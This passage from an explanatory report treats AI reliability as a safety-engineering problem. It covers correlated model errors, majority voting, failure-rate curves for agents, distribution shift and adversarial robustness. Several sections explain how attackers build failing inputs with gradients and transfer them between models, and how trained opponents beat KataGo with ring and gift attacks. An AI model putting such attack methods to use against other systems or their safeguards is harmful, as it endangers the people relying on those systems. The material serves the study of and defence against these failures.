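This measure is the share of two models' joint failures that a comparison of their answers would miss, not how often the models fail together. Joseph had argued that a voter can detect wrong answers when they differ, but on the Helm questions an average pair of models would differ on only about 40% of the questions that both got wrong.

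Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate which features of a pair of models were associated with greater agreement. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture added 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was about 13.5 points higher on Helm and about 5 points higher on Hugging Face. In a third data set, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions. Errors were again more correlated among accurate models, but a shared developer had no statistically significant effect. Fortuna and Bertalanič likewise found no clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and other pairs.

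Buying models from two suppliers is therefore weak evidence that their errors will differ. Two of the Helm models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

The correlation also affects tests in which one model marks another's work. In the simplest arrangement, the marker answers the question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own, so it passes any wrong answer that both models give. Kim and colleagues found that such markers overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer. In the earlier testing rule, d is the fraction of failures that the tester detects. It was lower for related models, so a given number of passed tests supports a weaker claim about them.

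### Faulty answer keys and tempting options

Models can agree on a wrong answer without having learned the same mistake. For instance, one wrong option may look more plausible than the others. If it attracts 70% of all errors and two other options attract 15% each, two unconnected models will match on 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or 53.5%, of the questions that both get wrong. That is not far below the 60% on Helm. The agreement then comes from the question, but it is still a problem for anyone who relies on a vote between models, because a similarly misleading input in service would mislead both in the same way.

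Errors in the answer key are different, because two models may both be right when they are marked wrong. Suppose that 3% of a key's answers are wrong, that each question has four options, and that two models err independently and choose at random among the wrong options. If each model is right 60% of the time, they give the same answer on about 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, the figure is about 73%, and both models gave the right answer on most of those questions. A few wrong answers in the key could therefore produce much of the link between accuracy and agreement that Kim and colleagues found. They are a less plausible explanation for the agreement among weak models, whose real errors greatly outnumber the mistakes in any reasonable key.

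Unequal difficulty makes two models err on the same questions more often, as Eckhardt and Lee's theorem implies. It matters less for this measure, because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched.

### Forecasts of real events

Events settle the answers to forecasting questions, so nobody can dispute the answer key. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Between pairs of models, these errors correlated at 0.742 to 0.822, with a mean of 0.771. Spiro compared this with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, taken from a 2014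 paper by Mannes and colleagues, and concluded that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise.

The comparison is less informative than it looks, because every forecaster's error is the forecast minus the same outcome, and this shared outcome makes the errors correlate. Suppose each event is a fair coin toss, and two good forecasters each answer 0.5 plus a small independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcome adds 0.5², or 0.25, to the variance of each forecaster's total error, and the independent error adds 0.01. The correlation between their total errors is therefore 0.25/0.26, or 0.96. The range for people is useful only if it comes from the same calculation on similar questions. A fairer test would use individual human forecasts of the same 568 events.

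Some of the correlation probably reflects mistakes that the models share. All three overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. They were also much less accurate than the Metaculus crowd, which had a mean squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model. The events were therefore more predictable than the models' forecasts suggest, although the crowd may have used news that the prompts did not contain.

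Leaked answers are another possible explanation, because some of the events happened years before the test and the models might have read about them during training. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were right and more than 95% sure. Without these questions, the mean correlation was slightly higher, at 0.781. Leaks that made all three models confident therefore don't explain the result, but the filter would miss a leak that made only one or two of them confident.

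### Variation between repeated runs

Other experiments give more support to the view that AI errors are random. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, which can act through software tools. Each agent attempted every task five times. One set of 165 tasks required skills such as web browsing and file handling, and another set of 26 simulated airline customer service.

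The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which makes the model choose the most probable piece of text at every step, but the results still varied. Computers round off the sums inside a model, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions and on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change one word, and the agent may then take a different course. Users could not change the temperature of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, so some of the variation in those models may come from ordinary sampling.

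If an agent passes a fraction p̂ of its five attempts at a task, its consistency score is (2p̂ − 1)². It scores 1 if it always passes or always fails, 0.36 if it passes four times and 0.04 if it passes three times. An agent that passed or failed at random with equal probability would average 0.2, because five results can't split evenly and are sometimes all the same. All the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. A weak model can also score well by failing the same tasks every time.

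Faulty answer keys do not seem to explain the variation. An earlier audit found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The agents were more accurate on this corrected set than on the full set, but not reliably more consistent.

This kind of variation makes a second attempt worthwhile. If an agent passes a task 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed 99.2% of the time, but someone has to recognise which one succeeded. Five attempts in a row will all succeed only 33% of the time.

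A vote can sometimes pick out the right answer without outside help. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a majority vote over several attempts raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish slips in reasoning, which differ between attempts, from gaps in knowledge, which produce the same failure every time. This distinction fits the small benefit of averaging in the Fermi experiment, where many errors may come from missing facts. But they report no new measurements, and they concede they have no way to tell in advance which kind of error a question will produce.

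### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

The constant failure rate that engineers use for pumps has also been applied to AI agents. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study by the research organisation METR, compared agents' success rates with the time that people need for the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human working time of the tasks that it completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability

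S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

An agent with a one-hour horizon would then complete 71% of half-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks. One justification is that a task consists of steps, like parts in series, and a failure at any step can end the attempt. The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues had measured 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

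Arbuzov and colleagues criticise a similar argument about text. According to this argument, if each fragment of an answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 fragments is right only 37% of the time, and long answers are almost never right. Yet models often write several coherent pages. Arbuzov and colleagues cite studies in which only about 5% to 10% of fragments depend heavily on distant context, and argue that serious errors occur mainly at these points. An answer of 1,000 fragments, each with a 0.5% chance of a serious error, would be right 0.7% of the time. If only 90 of the fragments carried that risk, it would be right 64% of the time. The failures might still be random, but an engineer would have to count only the fragments that carry the risk.

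In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had used the Weibull distribution, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

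The choice of curve greatly affects horizon estimates at high reliability. For an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of 52 seconds, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about 3 seconds. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

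The falling rate might come from mixing different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of four hours. The failure rate within each kind is constant.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 30 minutes | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 1 hour | 6% | 84% | 45% |
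| 2 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |

The average falls by about 1.5% per minute between 15 and 30 minutes, but by only about 0.4% per minute between one and two hours, because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that no curve of METR's type, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises during a task.

Repeated runs provide information that the curve doesn't. In the example, an agent that attempts a 30-minute task twice succeeds both times with probability 0.25² if the task is hard and 0.92² if it is easy. The average is 45%, which is also the agent's success rate on one-hour tasks. If the failure rate within each task is constant and hard tasks are equally common at every length, requiring two successes should lower the success rate exactly as much as doubling the task's length.

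In METR's records, two successes were more common than that. For the strongest models, Zhao's median estimates imply that requiring a second success was equivalent to making the task only about 1.3 or 1.4 times as long, depending on the edition of the data. This may mean that agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, or that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. The records don't show which explanation is right, because nobody observed the same task at several lengths. In the newer data, the result was no longer statistically clear for any of the ten strongest models when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed.

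Zhao cites a finding from Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Nguyen and Fithian's own model allows runs by one agent on one task to be correlated even after it accounts for the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. The finding is compatible with the low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found, because METR's tasks take people anything from seconds to many hours, and agents give mixed results mainly on tasks near the limit of their ability.

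### Longer tasks and larger models

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues (2026) measured directly how much of a model's error is random. They divided the error into squared bias, which comes from the same mistake in every run, and variance, which comes from differences between runs, as when a model switches between answers. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". They describe failures from bias as looking like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, and failures from variance as looking like industrial accidents.

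Incoherence increased with the length of the models' reasoning and actions, even after the researchers controlled for task difficulty. Random slips have more opportunities to change the result in a long task than in a short answer. The Fermi experiment involved only short answers, and in the median model, differences between answers to the same question accounted for about 9% of the error variance.

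The effect of model size differed between experiments. In an artificial environment that the researchers built to check their findings, variance came to make up most of the error as the models grew. But variance's share of the error can rise even when random errors become less frequent. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.03, its incoherence is 25%. A larger model with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.02 has an incoherence of 67%, although it makes fewer errors of both kinds. Repeated attempts would remove a larger share of the larger model's errors, provided that the correct answer is the most common one.

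### A vote that assumes independence

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Lyzr, describes a system that breaks office work into small actions, sends each action to several cheap models and takes the majority answer. The name refers to a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million. If each model errs on 5% of actions, independently of the others, the probability that at least 7 of 13 models err is about 1.03 in a million, which meets the standard.

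The paper also gives a formula for correlated errors. With probability ρ, all the agents have the same result, right or wrong, and otherwise they err independently. If p is the error rate of one agent and P is the error rate of the vote under independence, the system's error rate is

ρp + (1 − ρ)P.

The first term plays the same role as βp in the beta-factor model, and adding agents does not reduce it. With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, the system's error rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, or 500 errors per million, which is nearly 150 times the target.

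The January 2026 version of the paper nevertheless puts the tolerable correlation at about 0.99 for 11 agents. This comes from an algebraic slip. Setting the formula equal to the target and solving for ρ gives

ρ = (3.4 × 10⁻⁶ − P) / (p − P).

The paper has p − 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ in the numerator, which gives 1 − ρ instead of ρ. For 13 agents, the correct limit on ρ is about 0.00005. With 11 agents, the system misses the target even if ρ is zero, because P is 5.8 × 10⁻⁶. Patel and colleagues report correlations far above the limit: 0.42 for copies of one model, 0.18 when they varied the temperature and 0.08 for models from different families. At 0.08, the formula gives about 4,000 errors per million for 13 agents.

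Patel and colleagues call the formula an upper limit, but they prove this only for the case in which the agents either all have the same result or err independently. Other patterns of error with the same correlation can be better or worse. The table assumes 13 agents, each with an overall error rate of 5%.

| Pattern of errors | Correlation between two agents | System errors per million |
|---|---|---|
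| Independent | 0 | 1 |
| Difficulty varies smoothly between actions (a beta distribution) | 0.01 | 13 |
| All agents have the same result on 1% of actions | 0.01 | 500 |
| Each agent errs 60% of the time on one action in 640, and 4.9% of the time on the rest | 0.01 | 1,200 |

All three correlated systems miss the target, but their error rates differ by a factor of more than 90. The correlation between pairs of agents is therefore not enough to calculate how often the majority will be wrong. An engineer needs to know how often most of the agents fail on the same action, which was also the important quantity in the experiments with separately written programs.

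The paper reports that its system reached 3.4 errors per million in three business applications. By the earlier 3/p rule, demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 880,000 actions with no errors and a reliable check of every answer. The paper also reports 1,100 errors per million with five agents, which is hard to reconcile with its reported correlation of 0.08. That rate is close to the 1,160 expected if errors were independent, whereas the paper's own formula gives about 5,100 at that correlation. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the agents share. They write that voting failed in their tests only on ambiguous tasks and on tasks that needed specialist knowledge none of the agents had.

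## Tests with changed and adversarial inputs

How often a shared error causes failures depends on how often the system receives inputs that trigger it. That frequency can change even if nobody changes the system. A plant may start running at night, a company may gain customers in another country, or an attacker may search for inputs that make the system fail and submit only those.

### When the operational profile changes

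The earlier formula p = Σ Q(x) f(x) adds up the probabilities of the inputs on which the system fails. Suppose the operational profile changes from Q to Q′ while the system and the right answers stay the same. The new failure probability is

p′ = Σ Q′(x) f(x) = Σ [Q′(x) / Q(x)] Q(x) f(x) ≤ r × p,

where r is the largest value of Q′(x)/Q(x) for any input. If no input becomes more than ten times as common, a system that used to fail on one input in a million will fail on at most one in 100,000. This costs at most one safety integrity level, because each level covers a factor of ten. The failure probability rises by the full factor only if every failing input becomes ten times as common.

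The camera and trained model described earlier failed once per million hours in clear daylight and 90 times per million hours at night in steam. One test hour in ten was at night in steam, so the average was 9.9 failures per million hours. If the plant later spends half its hours in night-time steam, those conditions become five times as common, so the average can be at most 5 × 9.9 = 49.5 failures per million hours. The exact average is 45.5.

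An engineer can do this calculation only with separate results for each condition. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes the same correction for existing test sets. The tester divides the tests into classes and weights each class by its modelled probability in use instead of its share of the tests. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes how to repeat the correction while the system is running. Its estimate of the failure probability in a class after t failure-free tests is 1/(t + 2), the same rule applied earlier to the company with ten successful products. Suppose a system has passed all 998 of its daytime tests and all 98 of its night tests, and a tenth of its demands come at night. Its estimated failure probability per demand is 0.9/1,000 + 0.1/100 = 0.0019. If half the demands start to come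 at night, the estimate rises to 0.0055, and about 260 more failure-free night tests would bring it back to 0.0019.

None of this helps with inputs that never came up before. For these inputs, Q(x) is zero, the ratio has no upper limit, and the old record contains no information. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that nobody can fully characterise the input distribution of a system as complex as a self-driving car, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in operation.

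### When someone chooses the inputs

An attacker can make the ratio very large. Suppose 1,000 equally likely inputs account for a failure probability of one in a million, so each comes up once in a billion inputs. An attacker who knows one of them can submit only that input. This makes it a billion times as common as before, and a deterministic system fails every time.

Finding such an input may not take long. If a system fails on one in a million inputs, someone who draws inputs at random from the ordinary profile has a 95% chance of hitting a failure within three million tries, which take 50 minutes at 1,000 tries a second. An assessor needs the same number of failure-free tests to support a claim of one failure in a million.

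Some safety engineers conclude that probability doesn't apply to attacks. Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, argues that a changed load on a machine changes the probabilities, while a hacker makes them inapplicable. The book chapter *The Notion of Security Risk* also rejects probability as a measure of security risk. Strictly, the formula still holds, but an attacker who knows where f(x) = 1 can choose Q′ to favor those inputs, so the old failure rate sets no useful limit. The effort needed to find a failing input is more informative.

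### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a machine-learning system and the data it receives in use. Such shifts can happen without an attacker, for example when a robotaxi enters a new city or a hospital buys a model developed elsewhere.

The inputs may change while the right answer to each stays the same. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) gives the example of a network that learned from clear, sunny images and struggles in rain. The limit r × p applies here, although r may be very large if the training data contained little rain.

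Class frequencies may also change. Suppose a model inspects bearings, detects 90% of the worn ones and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones. If 1% of bearings are worn, it misses one worn bearing in every 1,000 inspected, and only 15% of its alarms are correct. In an older plant where 20% are worn, it misses 20 in every 1,000, but 82% of its alarms are correct. The overall error rate rises only from 5.05% to 6%, because false alarms become rarer as missed bearings become more common, so it is of little use to an engineer who cares mainly about missed bearings.

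Finally, the relation between input and correct answer may change. Suppose the model identifies worn bearings by their hum, and the plant then switches to a supplier whose bearings make the same hum even when they are in good condition. The correct answer for the same recording is now different. In the formula, f has changed although nobody altered the program, so the limit r × p no longer holds.

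A model is especially vulnerable to such changes if it relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalises this by splitting each input into a part that has the same relation to the answer in training and in use, and a spurious part that does not. Suppose a workshop photographs 95% of its worn bearings on a blue bench and 95% of its sound ones on a grey shelf. A model that uses only the background will be right 95% of the time on test photographs from that workshop, but will do no better than guessing at a workshop that photographs every bearing on a white table.

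Models may learn the background even when the real difference is easy to learn. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied this failure in simple tasks where one would expect a model to succeed. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, they traced it to two kinds of skew, geometric and statistical, that spurious features create in the training data.

### Image benchmarks, old and new

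In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build new test sets with no shift from the originals. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare image classifiers. Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs, called ImageNetV2, from the same website and a similar period, and hired workers on the same platform to check the labels under the same instructions. They also built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images. Accuracy on the new images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

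More accurate models generally lost fewer points, which Recht and colleagues took as a sign of progress. A reliability engineer would look at how much the error rate grew, and by that measure the better models did worse:

| Test set and model | Errors on original images | Errors on new images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features | 14.4% | 26.9% | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 4.1% | 10.3% | 2.5 |
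| CIFAR-10, best model | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.8 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 43.5% | 56.0% | 1.3 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 25.8% | 38.1% | 1.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 17.1% | 27.8% | 1.6 |

Chance can't explain the drops, because with 10,000 images the random error in accuracy is about one percentage point. The ranking of the models hardly changed, which suggests that years of tuning had not fitted them to the old test images, since later models should then have lost more than earlier ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. Small choices in how people select test images can therefore change a measured failure rate by a factor of two or more.

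Seven years later, models still score lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) compares five ways to fine-tune CLIP (train it further for a particular task). CLIP is a model that learned to match images with text. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, all five versions scored 81% to 83% on ImageNet and 9 to 11 points lower on ImageNetV2, about the same drop as the best model of 2019. The comparison also covers sketches, artistic and other non-photographic renditions, and ImageNet-A, which *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes as unaltered photographs that are difficult for standard ImageNet models.

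| Test images | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9% | 70.6% |
| Sketches | 48.3% | 45.1% |
| Renditions | 77.6% | 65.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 50.1% | 36.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more accurate on photographs like those in its training data and less accurate on other images. The four more careful methods reduced this loss, but the model was still less accurate on renditions and ImageNet-A than it was before fine-tuning. All five methods raised the ImageNet score, so a developer who looked only at that score would have seen an improvement each time.

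### Changed prompts

Language models can be just as sensitive to how people write. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports accuracy before and after changes that would not mislead most readers. Rewording the sentences in a task about who receives an object raised the error rate from 2% to 29%, a more than 14-fold increase. Typing mistakes in a task about prices raised it from 4% to 20%. An irrelevant addition to multiple-choice questions raised it from 35% to 45%, and longer text in another task raised it from 3% to 4%, so no single safety factor would suit all four cases.

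*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) trained three fairly small models on prompts from one period, user group or region and tested them on prompts from another. It compared each answer with one from the same model trained on the kind of prompts used in the test. When the user group or region differed, the mismatched version lost 88% of the comparisons and won 1% or 2%. When only the period differed, it lost 44% and won 37%. Model size made little difference. The worse answer in a comparison may still have been acceptable, so an engineer can't convert these figures into a failure rate.

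### Predicting performance under shift

Performance under shift is sometimes predictable. The models of Recht and colleagues lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%.

A model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet should therefore score about 68.6% on ImageNetV2. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similarly strong relationships for satellite images, wildlife photographs and several other shifts, across different types of model and amounts of training. The relationship was weaker for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 and for a collection of tissue images.

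Fitting the line normally requires some labelled data from the new conditions. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a method that requires no labels for the new data. The engineer measures how often pairs of models agree with each other on the old data and on the new data, and fits a line to the agreement rates. On six of the eight shifts in the study, accuracy and agreement both followed lines with almost the same slope and offset, after a standard transformation of the percentages. In such cases, the engineer can use the agreement line to estimate accuracy on the new data. If the agreement rates do not follow a line, the accuracies probably don't either.

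Agreement can be informative even when the models' confidence is misleading. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such prediction methods. On the RxRx1 dataset, the models' stated confidence differed widely from their accuracy, but agreement still ranked the models almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.979). However, ranking models correctly is easier than predicting their failure rates.

Spurious features can break the method without warning. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) shows that they bend the line into a crescent and push agreement above accuracy, which makes the estimate too optimistic. This probably happens because models that have all learned the same spurious feature, such as the blue bench, agree even when they are wrong. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that when the training data contained both spurious colours and wrong labels, and the models fitted those labels completely,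 the models that did better on ordinary data did worse under the shift. The usual relationship returned when the researchers removed the wrong labels or stopped training early.

Tools that predict individual failures can also become less accurate when inputs change. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested a small classifier that uses a robot controller's internal values to predict what kind of failure is coming, so that an operator can choose between a stop, a retry and a handover to a person. On a real robot, the classifier was 171% better on familiar tasks than always predicting the most common kind of failure, but only 8% better on new tasks. In the study of reworded prompts, internal signals that influence the model's answer predicted errors on changed inputs more reliably than other internal signals did.

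### How attackers find failing inputs

An attacker who has a copy of a neural network can find inputs that make it fail by using the same mathematics that trained it. Training uses the gradient, which measures how the error responds to a small change in each weight. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, calculates how the error responds to a small change in each pixel of an image, and changes the pixels to increase the error.

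A very simple classifier might multiply each pixel value by a weight, add the results and report "worn" if the total is positive. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. In this example, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker changes each value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in whichever direction raises the score. Because the changes all add up, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only 0.015, because most of the changes cancel out. The deliberate change moves the score about 388 times as far, so a tester who adds random noise to thousands of images might never see a failure.

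In the comparison of fine-tuned CLIP models, the original model and all five fine-tuned versions kept nearly nine-tenths of their ImageNet accuracy on ImageNetV2, but their accuracy fell to 0.00% on adversarially altered ImageNet images. Good results on naturally changed inputs are therefore no evidence that a model can resist an attacker.

Attackers can also search for failures without gradients. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes an opponent for a model that plays chess by predicting the next move. At each turn, the opponent picks the legal move most likely to make the model reply with an illegal one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that searches for varied situations in which a game-playing agent does badly, without needing a trained opponent.

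An input that fools one model often fools another, because models that learn the same task from similar data respond to similar features. Suppose a second simple classifier's weights have the same sizes as the first's, and the same signs for 60% of the pixel values. The attacker's changes push its score the intended way on those values and the wrong way on the other 40%, so the net effect is a fifth of 5.9, or about 1.2. That is still nearly 80 times the effect of random noise, and the attacker didn't need access to the second classifier. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the altered image is a hard input for the whole population of models.

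### The Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The best programs are far stronger than any person. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and KataGo beat ELF OpenGo early in its own training. Many amateurs and professionals have practised and analysed games with KataGo since 2019, so it has a long operating record against human play.

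Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. Their first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. After a simple rule against early passing was added to KataGo, the opponent lost all 1,000 games.

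Wang and colleagues then trained a new opponent against the protected version. The opponent gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. This attack also worked without the passing rule. The table shows the attack's results as KataGo searched further ahead. Each visit is one step of the search, in which KataGo examines a possible continuation.

| KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
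|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, a move takes more than an hour on a fast home computer. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stayed above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones. A monitor that relied on this estimate would usually have raised the alarm too late.

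The opponent plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by steering games towards positions that KataGo misjudges and that had rarely come up in ordinary play. KataGo had this weakness throughout its years of use, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it before.

### How far the attack transferred

Without further training, the opponent won 6.1% of its games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low compared with its 97% against KataGo, but a player that loses to amateurs should almost never beat either program. The opponent was also at a disadvantage because it planned as if it were still playing KataGo.

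A person was much better at adapting the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot under normal conditions on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, and beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai in the same way. The programs clearly share the weakness, although the automatic attack seldom exploited it outside KataGo.

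The protection a designer gets from using diverse systems depends on the attacker. Three different Go programs that checked each other would probably have stopped most attacks by the original opponent, but they would offer much less protection against a person who understands their common weakness or an opponent trained on all three.

### What later defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original opponent had lost all 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained their opponent further, and, using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits.

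Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence in later versions of KataGo, along with two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network used in KataGo and most other Go programs. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

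| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
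| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and the rule against repeating a position then prevents it from recapturing. Training this attacker took about 6% of the computation used to train KataGo. The separate attacker in the table took less than 5%, and the final-round attacker took 26%.

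The defences made attacks harder. The version with nine rounds of training beat all the earlier attackers, and the separate attacker rarely beat it at 4,096 visits. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training against them. But a player who had learned the general idea of a ring would not need separate training for each shape, and Tseng and colleagues note that people find all the variants easy to handle. Training against each attack in turn is like correcting a program for each failing input in a bug report without finding the underlying fault.

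The vision transformer program had no convolutional network but was still vulnerable, losing 2.5% of games at 512 visits even to the original opponent. This is evidence against the suggestion by KataGo's developer that the weakness arises because convolutional networks judge groups of stones by a local rule that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect the training method. All these programs learn mainly from games against themselves, so they seldom meet an opponent with a different style. If the training method is the cause, a designer who wants diversity should vary it as well as the type of network.

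It's hard to know how far these results apply beyond Go. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues think Go should be an unusually favourable case for robustness, because attackers can make only legal moves and the programs play far better than people. They also count image classifiers and large language models, whose safeguards attackers have repeatedly defeated, among the systems that fail badly on adversarial inputs.

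### What certified robustness guarantees

Each Go defence failed against an attack that its developers had not tried. Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a model's answer, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

If an attacker can change each pixel value by at most 1/255, the score of the simple classifier above can move by at most 5.9. This proves that no such change can alter the classification of an image with a score of 7, though one could alter that of an image with a score of 4. Exact calculations of this kind are usually too slow for large networks, so researchers calculate an upper limit on the effect, layer by layer, or use randomised smoothing.

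In randomised smoothing, the system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and returns the most common answer. Let a be the share of all possible noisy copies that get this answer. The answer then can't change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(a),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and a = 0.9, the limit is 0.64. An attacker could change ten of the 150,528 values by a fifth of their full range and stay within it, or change every value by less than half of the smallest brightness step. Because the system can only estimate a from a sample of copies, the proof holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

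The certificate applies to one image and one kind of change. A slight rotation, a patch of steam or a sticker can easily exceed the limit, and the certificate then guarantees nothing. It also does not show that the original answer was right.

An engineer who wants a failure probability still has to test representative images. Suppose the model classifies 70% of them correctly and has a certificate for each of those answers. An attacker who can only make changes within the limit can then cause failures on at most 30% of such images. The 70% is an estimate for one operational profile, and it may fall when the profile changes.

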